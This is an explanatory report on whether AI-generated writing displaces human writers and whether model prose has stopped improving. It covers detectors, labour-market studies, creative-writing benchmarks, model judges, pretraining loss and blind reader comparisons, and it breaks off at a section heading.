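# Is AI Writing Displacing Human Writers, and Has Its Quality Stopped Improving?

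## The two questions and how each can be tested

AI writing is prose produced by a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. It became a mass product in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests. By early 2026, about half of new English-language web articles were written mainly by AI, according to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite.

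The debate over AI writing raises two questions. The first is whether model prose still improves from one generation of models to the next or has levelled off. The second is whether human writers lose work, pay or readers because of it. The quality of the prose is a poor guide to whether writers lose work, though people often assume that bad prose cannot take anybody's job and that good prose must. A shop that needs 400 descriptions of garden chairs may be content with flat prose, and a novelist's readers may want that novelist's next book however well a machine writes. Testing the first question requires readers to compare texts, while testing the second requires records of orders, hours and earnings.

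### How a language model comes to write

Training starts with a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that opens "The study found that", where a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually follows more probable. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Always picking the most probable token gives dull, repetitive text, and picking at random from the whole range soon gives nonsense, so most systems have a setting called temperature that controls how often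 the program picks less probable tokens.

This first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write more questions instead of answering.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on requests paired with good responses. Human raters, or other models, then compare several answers to the same request, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores an answer by how much people would probably like it. In an automatic loop, the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, the reward model supplies every reward at this stage, so no human rater scores the answers the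 model learns from.

Raters' tastes therefore pass into the prose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the method, warns that the method can amplify raters' biases, including a preference for length. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings, from news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and compared continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of those from base models. Post-training thus seems to introduce most of what such software detects as AI style, at least in the models they compared.

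A user who wants some other style can prompt the model or fine-tune it. Prompting means putting instructions and examples into the request, which leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a chosen body of text, such as one author's complete works, which changes its parameters or adds a small set of new ones. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used both methods to produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of well-known authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so a test of prompted text is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can do. Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author. It is less clear how many people will be able to fine-tune. OpenAI, whose model these researchers used, closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new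 customers in May 2026 and will not let existing customers start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Anyone with the hardware can still fine-tune models whose parameters are downloadable.

### Three senses of "plateau"

A plateau is a levelling-off, and the word settles nothing until the speaker says of what.

It may refer to the share of published text that is AI-written. Researchers estimate this by running detection software on a sample of web pages, and the result depends a good deal on which pages they sample. Graphite found that the AI share of *new* articles has been flat since early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled *all* pages that an automated crawler could reach, and found that the share with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose faster after January 2025 than before. The studies differ in languages and definitions, but both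 results could be true even if they didn't. If half of each year's new pages come from AI, the share among all pages keeps rising towards half as new pages are added. Neither study's figures measure quality. Graphite suspects that the share of new articles stalled because publishers found that AI-written articles do poorly in search results, which could happen while the prose was improving.

The claim that the *best* model prose has stopped improving is a different one, and it can be tested with blind comparisons, in which readers choose between texts without knowing who or what wrote them. A single comparison measures quality at only one point in time. Measuring a trend requires testing successive models on the same tasks with similar readers, and using each model as skilfully as anyone knows how. The test must also leave room for higher scores, because scores near the maximum level off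 even if the writing is still improving.

Researchers can also test a chatbot's default prose, which is what it writes in response to a plain request with no examples or style instructions. They can give each new release the same requests, then have readers judge the answers or count recurring habits. Post-training shapes this prose so strongly that it can stay the same or get worse even when the new model, properly prompted or fine-tuned, writes better than its predecessor. A critic who types one line into a chatbot and an engineer who fine-tunes a model on a novelist's collected works can therefore both be right when they report opposite trends.

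### Displacement of texts, hours, pay and readers

Displacement means that human writers lose work, pay or sales they would have had without AI writing. Counting AI texts does not measure this loss.

In a hypothetical market, customers buy 100 short articles a year, and each takes a writer 5 hours, for a total of 500 hours of work. Some years later they buy 200 articles, but a model produces 100 of them with no writer involved, so AI writes half the texts. If the other 100 articles still take 5 hours each, writers still work 500 hours. If those writers also use AI and need only 3 hours per article, their hours fall 40%, to 300, although they deliver as many articles as before. A saving of that size is realistic. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time that college-educated professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%.

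Writers' pay can change independently of their hours. Suppose writers produce 100 articles at $200 each, and each takes 5 hours, so they earn $40 an hour. If the time drops to 3 hours and the fee holds, they earn the same total, or about $67 an hour, and can sell the freed time elsewhere. If buyers learn of the saving and cut the fee to $120, the hourly rate stays at $40 and total income falls from $20,000 to $12,000. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes a study that found a similar divergence on the freelance marketplace Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in AI-exposed writing services had 2% fewer jobs a month but 5% lower monthly earnings.

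Human writers can also lose readers. In the example, 200 articles compete for attention that once went to 100. If people read no more than before, the human articles could lose up to half their audience, even though commissions and fees stay the same. A writer on a fixed fee may not notice, but an author who lives on sales will, because each work earns less. This fall in earnings per work is usually called dilution.

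The example also assumes that without AI, the market would have kept buying 100 articles. If it would instead have grown to 150, all written by people at 5 hours each, then writers lost 250 hours of work that a before-and-after count would not include.

### What the buyer pays for

Writing is several trades, and the exposure of each depends on what its buyers want.

Buyers of routine commercial copy (product descriptions, company blogs, marketing text) mainly want visitors and sales. Graphite describes companies that used AI-generated text to attract traffic because they wanted to avoid spending hundreds of dollars on human writers. Buyers can also stop hiring writers without leaving a record of it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which compares ChatGPT use with Upwork job posts, suggests that people may now draft such pieces themselves instead of hiring a freelancer.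 Adequate prose is enough for this work, so a plateau in AI quality at or above that level would not protect the writers who do it.

News organisations sell facts that somebody has gathered and checked. A model can turn a press release or a set of match results into an article, but that saves only the work of writing it up. How much a newsroom loses therefore depends on how much of its work was writing up.

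Readers of genre fiction, such as romance or fantasy, buy satisfying stories of a familiar kind, and the keenest read a great many. Speed and volume matter more here than in literary work, where readers usually want a particular voice and often a particular author. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), trained writers learned after a blind comparison that they had preferred AI text. Many then located the worth of writing in process and intention instead of the finished page. If book buyers feel the same, and the view is not just a consolation among writers, a blind comparison leaves out part of what a literary author sells.

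Film and television scripts are bought by studios rather than audiences. A studio pays for a draft that it can revise and film, and the amount of work for scriptwriters depends first on how many films and series studios order.

### How AI-text detectors work, and how they err

Estimates of how much text comes from AI depend on AI-text detectors, software that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. One common type learns from labelled examples. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes a detector of this type. Its developers paired human texts with AI texts of closely matching content and trained a classifier on them. They then ran the classifier over a large pool of human writing and added the texts it wrongly flagged, along with new AI counterparts, to the next round of training. Another type needs no labelled examples. It measures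 how predictable the wording is to a language model, since machine prose tends to be more predictable than human prose.

A false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI. A false negative, or missed text, is an AI text that it passes as human. Adjusting the detector's threshold to reduce one error increases the other. To measure false positives, Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 15,700 articles that almost certainly had human authors because they were published before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them. To measure missed texts, Graphite generated 2,000 articles with each of three recent models, and the detectors missed at most 2% on average.

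Error rates are higher on other material. Visokay and colleagues used a freely available version of Pangram that wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. It caught 72% of the AI texts in one English test collection. At the English rates, the detector would flag about 5% of web pages if 1% were AI-written, and about 21% if 25% were. A raw count can therefore be too high when AI text is rare and too low when it is common. Visokay and colleagues correct for both errors.

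Judgments about whether a single text is AI-written are less reliable than estimates of the share of AI-written texts in a collection. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays of which 100 are AI-written, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of the same detector's flags are right. Schnell also states that when human and AI texts are equally common, no detector can have an error rate below ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when both sources produce every text with the same probability, to 1, when no text could come from both. The limit is above zero because people and models can write some of the same texts, such as "Thank you for your order".

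Mixed authorship causes detectors the most trouble in practice. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After a light AI edit, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%, and when the researchers reworked AI rewrites to sound human, both detectors missed over 96%. Results also depend heavily on how a study counts a "mixed" verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed verdicts as AI and accepted low-confidence ones.

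### Why a fall after November 2022 is not enough

A drop in writers' work after ChatGPT appeared would not be enough to show that AI caused it, because other things changed at around the same time. The US central bank had been raising interest rates since March 2022, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, lists interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work as possible reasons for weaker employment in jobs exposed to AI. A simple before-and-after count would be misleading in television, for example. The WGA, the union of US screenwriters, counted 1,319 fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before, and it blames companies' spending cuts. The writers had also been on strike for nearly five months in 2023, and one of them told OPB (2024), a public broadcaster, that streaming companies were already pulling back in 2022.

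A comparison group helps to separate these causes. Researchers find workers who face the same economy but whose tasks AI does less well, then subtract the change in that group from the change among writers. One study in the *AI and jobs* review found that job posts for freelance writing fell by 30% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. This figure excludes any slump common to both.

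The subtraction is only as reliable as the match between the groups. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) attributes the gap to AI only if the groups moved together before ChatGPT's release and a lasting gap opened afterwards. Across all occupations, US postings for AI-exposed jobs did fall relative to others, but the decline began before 2022 and the gap stopped widening after 2023, so the economists saw little sign of a distinct AI effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, read the evidence on young workers differently and argue that interest rates poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. That argument concerns the whole labour market, where writers are such a small group that copywriters could lose much of their work without noticeably changing the national figures.

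Freelancers also complicate the comparison because they can change trades. If copywriters who lose clients start bidding for the comparison group's jobs, they push down earnings there too, and the measured gap is smaller than the harm.

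## Scores of successive models on writing tests, 2019 to 2026

Newer models mostly score higher than older ones in public rankings of creative writing. Critics of AI writing, however, often say that its prose stopped improving years ago, even as the same models became much better at technical work. Other language models do most of the judging in these rankings, and their judgments often differ from those of skilled human readers.

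### The case for a plateau

The journalist Jasmine Sun argued in *The Atlantic* that AI writing peaked, in a sense, with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. She summarised her case soon afterwards in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026). Her claim is easier to defend for style than for coherence. GPT-2 was a base model that had not been trained to be a polite assistant, so it did not write like one, but it often became incoherent within a page.

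Sun gives three reasons why models write badly: good writing is hard to evaluate and so hard to train for, companies have other priorities in post-training, and models lack the experience of the world that good writing draws on. She thinks the evaluation problem may be the easiest to solve, because companies handle it so poorly. One evaluator told her about having to count exclamation marks to assess tone and to grade fan fiction for "factuality". Better-qualified judges could write better criteria. Only the lack of experience would limit models permanently, and she makes that argument mainly about nonfiction, where a writer has to go out and talk to people.

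Sceptics also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the economist Tyler Cowen in late 2025 that he expected a future model to write "a real poet's okay poem" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He declined to say whether that would be GPT-6 or GPT-7. Sun presents the remark as a low limit on how good AI writing will get. But when Cowen predicted in the same interview that models would get to 8.8 out of 10 and perhaps never to 10, Altman replied that they would reach 10 and that Cowen wouldn't care, because people value great art partly for the person who made it.

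The two also disagreed about how a model could get that far. Cowen worried that training on rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria, would produce very good poems but might keep models from writing great ones, since a great poem may not fit any rubric. Altman answered that people who cannot write such a poem may still recognise one, and that their judgments could guide training. Neither said that models had already stopped improving.

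In *Bits In, Bits Out*, an early 2026 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel argues that if language models were a new source of intelligence, that intelligence should have appeared first in writing, because the models are made from text. Yet six years after GPT-3, he finds little good writing and nothing in prose like "move 37", the move with which AlphaGo astonished Go experts in 2016. Older models could already write good short passages, which he takes as a sign that the upper limit has hardly moved. He also finds that a model's first draft is often better than its last, so it cannot improve even a short essay by revising it alone.

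Hoel's evidence comes largely from what people publish, which depends on who uses the models as well as on how well the models write. If a better model leads more careless people to publish, the average published text can get worse even though the model has improved. He also asked Anthropic's latest model for a children's book without guidance, and it produced a sentimental story about shining by being yourself. This is a fair test of the model's default prose but weaker evidence of a trend, because he did not compare the story with an older model's answer to the same request.

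### How creative-writing benchmarks work

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the results in the same way. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a short-story benchmark built by the developer Lech Mazur. Each story must include ten specified elements, such as a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. Seven language models grade the story on 16 questions, which cover qualities such as plot, character and originality, as well as how well the story uses each element. The final score is an average on a scale from 0 to 10.

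The required elements make stories easier to compare and prevent a model from submitting the same polished story every time. They also reward fitting ten unrelated items into a short text, a skill few literary editors look for. Scores on this scale end in August 2025 because later versions of the test no longer give absolute grades.

EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 combines a rubric with direct comparisons. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, which gives 96 texts. A model judge scores the texts against the rubric and also picks the better of two texts by different models. The benchmark turns these choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. In the standard Elo formula, a model with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ in this share of comparisons:

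1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points to winning 76%. Elo ratings have no maximum, so they can keep rising after grades out of ten have bunched near the top. But they only compare models with one another, so a rating of 2,000 does not correspond to any fixed standard of prose. Ratings from two dates are comparable only if the judge and the method of linking old and new models stay the same.

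### Scores by model generation

The EQ-Bench ratings rise steeply. LLM Stats ranks xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, from November 2025, first, with 1,722 points. EVY, which sells a writing assistant, gives April 2026 ratings of 2,216 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 2,024 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1,991 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Taken at face value, the difference between Grok-4.1 Thinking and Opus 4.7 means the judge would prefer the newer model's text about 19 times in 20.

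That figure may be unreliable because the two lists come from different dates and intermediaries, and LLM Stats covers only 13 models. LLM Stats also ranks a Qwen model's rubric score of 87.5% in the same column as Elo ratings, which are a different kind of number. The direction of the change is more believable than its size. All of these ratings predate GPT-6.

Scores on narrower measures have changed much less. NC Bench's *AI-ism word frequency* scores models on how often they use words that readers associate with AI, and a higher score should mean fewer of them. The results below come from a scenario in which the request includes detailed writing rules.

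| Model | Released | Average score | Range of five results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 41.0% | 35–53% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 45.1% | 32–61% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 62.5% | 56–75% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 49.9% | 37–68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 45.4% | 16–64% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 57.5% | 45–68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 49.8% | 44–64% |
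| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 52.0% | 29–66% |

Anthropic's models gained about 11 points in a year, while OpenAI's fell and then partly recovered. With only five results per model and such wide ranges, most of these differences could be due to chance. A user who complained in early 2026 that the same overused words kept appearing would have had some basis for the complaint.

Prose variety has also changed little. On NC Bench's *Prose Variety*, GPT-5.4 scores 81.3% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scores 77.7%. The gap is much wider on the site's broader creative-writing score, where GPT-5.4 gets 90.9% and Llama 76.5%. Varied prose is not always good, and a weak model may vary its sentences only because it is erratic.

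Coherence scores offer better evidence of improvement, at least among small models. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), Singh, Eyasir and colleagues gave 160 story tasks to six models with downloadable parameters. Their main score multiplies the share of instructions a story follows by its rating for structure, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models received all the instructions at once, Mistral 7B, from 2023, scored 0.41 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.49. Two models from 2026, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, scored 0.55 and 0.65. But IBM's Granite 4 H Tiny, from 2025, scored lowest, at 0.33. The models also differ in size, so age does not explain the whole gap.

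Singh and colleagues then gave the models the same instructions one at a time over five to nine messages, which is closer to how many people use a chatbot. The average score fell from 0.49 to 0.35. Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its score, while Mistral 7B kept 56%. A benchmark that states the whole task at the start may therefore overstate the quality users get.

### How often model judges agree with people

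Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested the judges themselves. They collected stories, poems, speeches, advertisements and other texts from 20 language models and removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the instructions. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair of texts if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. The resulting test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. A judge's score is the percentage of pairs in which it picks the text the annotators preferred, so guessing would give 50%.

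Standard reward models, the kind most common in post-training, chose the better text for creativity, style and emotional resonance 52.7% of the time on average, and general-purpose language models did so 53.9% of the time. Both figures are far below the 95% that reward models reach on a test of safety, factual accuracy and obedience to instructions. The models seem good at finding faults but poor at telling competent writing from excellent writing.

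Some models judged better than the averages suggest. With 1,200 pairs, guessing would almost always score between 47% and 53%. On the English pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7% and Doubao 1.5 Pro 68.7%, while OpenAI's o3, a model built for difficult reasoning, scored 48.1%. The best result, 81.8% on the English pairs, came from a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. Two other reward models that reason first scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, so reasoning first is not enough to make a model a good judge.

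Ying and colleagues also report that judges' agreement with the annotators varies widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 80% of English poetry pairs but only 35% of script pairs. Each category has just 20 to 40 pairs, however, so either figure could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. Their finding that larger reward models do no better rests partly on suspicious scores. In English, models with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters have identical scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

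The human side of the test is also limited, because four people set the standard for English and other readers might have chosen differently. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, drew on a much larger group by collecting story pairs from the discussion site Reddit, 2,480 for testing judges and 43,827 for training new ones. Ying and colleagues object that Reddit votes also reflect popularity and when a story appeared. A judge trained on such votes may learn what does well on Reddit, which only partly overlaps with good writing.

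Sun is more optimistic and thinks a model can already evaluate stories, even if it cannot yet write good ones. She gave Claude a detailed rubric based on her own taste and past work, and found its comments as good as those of many human editors. Her experience does not contradict the WritingPreferenceBench results, because the judges there had only a short general instruction. It also does not help much with public rankings, which need a judge that reflects more than one person's taste.

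Model judges may also have improved. Singh and colleagues compared scores from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, both released well after the models that Ying and colleagues tested, with scores from three human raters. The model and human scores were positively correlated on all five qualities, most strongly on structure. On originality, however, the models slightly preferred stories written from piecemeal instructions, while the human raters leaned towards those written from complete instructions. The difference in the human scores was small enough to be chance.

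### How a judge can flatten or inflate a trend

A poor judge makes real improvement hard to see. Suppose that skilled readers would prefer the new model's text in a share *p* of all pairs, and that the judge agrees with those readers in a share *a* of cases, whichever text is better. The new model's measured share of wins is then:

½ + (2*a* − 1)(*p* − ½)

If readers prefer the new model 80% of the time and the judge agrees with them 53.9% of the time, the new model wins only 52.3% of the judge's comparisons. In a test with a hundred or so pairs, that is indistinguishable from a tie. With a judge that agrees with readers 81.8% of the time, the new model wins 69.1%. In both cases the measured gain is smaller than the real one.

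A judge's bias can also raise a model's score without any improvement that readers would notice. For example, if a judge picks the more ornate text 80% of the time, and a new model writes the more ornate text in nine pairs out of ten, the new model wins 74% of the comparisons even if readers like both models equally. This is a realistic worry because training will raise the benchmark score, whether or not readers like the writing more, if the reward models used in post-training favour the same features as the benchmark's judge.

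Model judges are probably more reliable about early progress than about recent progress. Much of the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was in grammar, coherence and following the request, and judges detect faults in these areas well. Once most texts are free of such faults, the remaining differences are the kind that WritingPreferenceBench found judges weak at assessing. The steep rise in EQ-Bench ratings in 2026 could therefore reflect better writing, a closer match to the judge's preferences, or both.

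### What the fall in pretraining loss says about prose

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a base model predicts text it did not see in training, and it can be calculated without a judge. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. At 50%, it is 0.69.

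In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use the measure for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct token therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

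The flat stretch fits the complaints about prose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. If Sun is right that post-training served goals other than good writing, one would expect the small gains in prose and large gains elsewhere that critics reported. Sun published her article in March 2026, about a month after the loss began to fall faster, so the complaint mostly concerns earlier models.

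The curve may not be as sharp as it looks. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so changing the tokenizer can shift the loss even if the model is no better or worse. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's loss has been falling as well.

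OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in writing, because a model can become much better at predicting code without becoming better at predicting a novel. There is some evidence that the two improve together. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied how the abilities of downloadable models relate to their loss, and got similar results whether he measured the loss on code or on web text. However, he used a general index to measure those abilities, and OpenAI's models may behave differently.

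Even a low loss on novels would not show that a model writes good ones. Loss counts every token equally, and much of the gain may come from predicting ordinary sentences more confidently. It also measures the base model, whereas most readers see the assistant's prose. The fall in loss is good evidence that base models are improving again, but whether readers see better prose depends on what developers do to the base models afterwards.

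### Comparisons by human readers

Human readers could settle much of this by judging writing from old and new models side by side. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, runs a ranking called Hemingway-bench, in which screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals compare models on everyday writing requests and harder prompts. The company says that even leading models lose track of details, such as when a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. It argues that casual users miss such errors and reward prose that only looks impressive. Surge has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but readers can easily check the example for themselves. The ranking covers current models, so it doesn't show how they compare with those of 2023.

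Singh and colleagues had the same three people rate stories from models of several generations. They designed the test to compare complete instructions with piecemeal ones, so each model contributed only about eight pairs of stories. That is too few to trace a trend in style or originality, and the raters often gave the same story different scores. Ying and colleagues had annotators read the work of 20 models, but the models all dated from about the same time, and the published scores are for the judges rather than the models that did the writing.

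Researchers could easily make a proper comparison by giving new models the prompts from earlier benchmarks and having readers compare the results blind with the stories saved from those benchmarks. They would not need access to retired models. Until someone does this, the best-supported claim is that newer models follow instructions better and write more coherent stories. Claims that their style has improved, or that it peaked years ago, rest mostly on scores from model judges or on readers' memories of what earlier models wrote.

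## Trained writers against models in blind comparisons

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by asking expert and general readers to choose between their work blind. Expert readers clearly preferred the human writing when the models worked from a prompt, but slightly preferred the AI writing when the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works. General readers preferred the AI writing both times. The three models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the experiment can't show whether AI prose has improved since.

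### The task and the readers

Nearly all of the 28 writers were taking or had finished a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree for aspiring novelists and poets. They chose whom to imitate from a list of 50 acclaimed authors that included Han Kang, Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style by doctoral students of literature, and a detailed summary of what the new excerpt should contain, taken from a real passage by that author. The writers had no deadline and earned $75 for an excerpt of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human excerpts.

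The three models received the same instructions and samples, and each wrote one excerpt per author. Every human excerpt therefore had an AI counterpart with the same content.

Of the three, only GPT-4o could be fine-tuned through its maker's online service at the time. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of it for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the writers had imitated out of the training data. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with all three human versions, making 90 pairs in total.

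The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, but never judged their own work. The 516 general readers were college graduates born in the US or the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. In separate tasks, readers chose which excerpt was better written and which came closer to the author's style. For the style task, they also saw the author's original passage. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and they had to justify every choice in a few sentences. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

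### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 favours AI and a value below 1 favours the human writers. The table gives the share of choices that AI won, with the odds ratio in brackets.

| AI text and question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted, style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
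| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the shares because of how the researchers arranged their data. If AI wins a share *p* of the choices, its ordinary odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). A reader who takes 1.87 for ordinary odds will conclude that AI won 65% of the time. But the researchers entered each choice twice, once for the AI excerpt and once for the human one, and divided the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's odds:

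[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) / *p*] = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

The reported odds ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 1.87 is 1.37, which corresponds to a win probability of 57.8%, exactly the figure Chakrabarty and colleagues give in their supplement. The other fine-tuning results match in the same way. The match is only approximate for prompted text, because that odds ratio averages over three models.

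The paper reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI text six- to eight-fold, but they chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one. An early version seems to contain the same error. It reports that general readers chose prompted AI text in 61% of quality comparisons, but the odds ratio it gives, 1.55, corresponds to about 55%.

The experts' preference for fine-tuned prose is also less certain than the general readers'. It is based on 270 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 64%. That interval accounts for differences between readers but not for chance variation in the quality of the excerpts. Each fine-tuned model wrote a single excerpt, so this part of the experiment used only 30 AI texts, and another 30 might have done somewhat better or worse.

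The average for prompted text hides a large difference between models. Experts chose GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro for quality only 19% of the time, but chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43% of the time (interval 33% to 54%). A prompted model from 2024 was already fairly close to the trained writers, at least in short imitations. With fine-tuning, GPT-4o's share of expert choices rose from 19% to 58%, and its share of general readers' choices rose from 62% to 70%, although the fine-tuned versions covered only 30 of the 50 authors.

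### Why expert and general readers disagreed

Experts and general readers read the same prompted excerpts by GPT-4o and reached opposite verdicts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon analyse their written reasons in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, and these suggest that the two groups were looking for different things. General readers often praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Experts wrote longer justifications, 126 words on average against 79, and quoted more from the excerpts. They wrote about the narrator's point of view, the precision of the images and whether the prose explained too much.

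The imitations of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte show both the disagreement and the effect of fine-tuning. The content summary described a man who comes out to everyone he knows by email and gets only mild replies. GPT-4o's prompted version compared his possible subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks afterwards to an overcooked noodle. All three experts preferred the human version and objected to the AI's overdone imagery. The fine-tuned version was profane, full of internet slang and much odder, and all three experts preferred it to the human version. One praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice". A general reader who compared the same two excerpts had to reread the AI one and preferred the human version for its simple language.

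The wording of the quality question may have helped the models. It listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness for readers to consider, but not originality. Prompted models are reliably fluent, so a reader who applied those criteria literally had good reason to choose their writing.

General readers also agreed little with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when everyone agrees, ranged from 0.08 to 0.26 among general readers and from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts. General readers still shared a preference for AI, picking it 70% of the time when random choices would have given 50%, but they agreed little on which pairs it had won. The experts agreed most about the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts, so their 58% seems to combine clear wins and clear losses, with fewer near-ties than one might expect from that figure.

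How strongly general readers prefer fine-tuned text depends on which readers take part. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, 131 general readers chose it for quality 61% of the time (confidence interval 56–65%). After the researchers enlarged the group to 516, the figure was 70% (68–72%). The intervals do not overlap, so the later recruits probably liked the AI text more than the first ones did. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the group as generally representative of people who buy books, but they selected these readers by education, birthplace and record on the platform. People with degrees who earn about $15 an hour for reading excerpts may not buy literary novels.

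### Results for thirty authors

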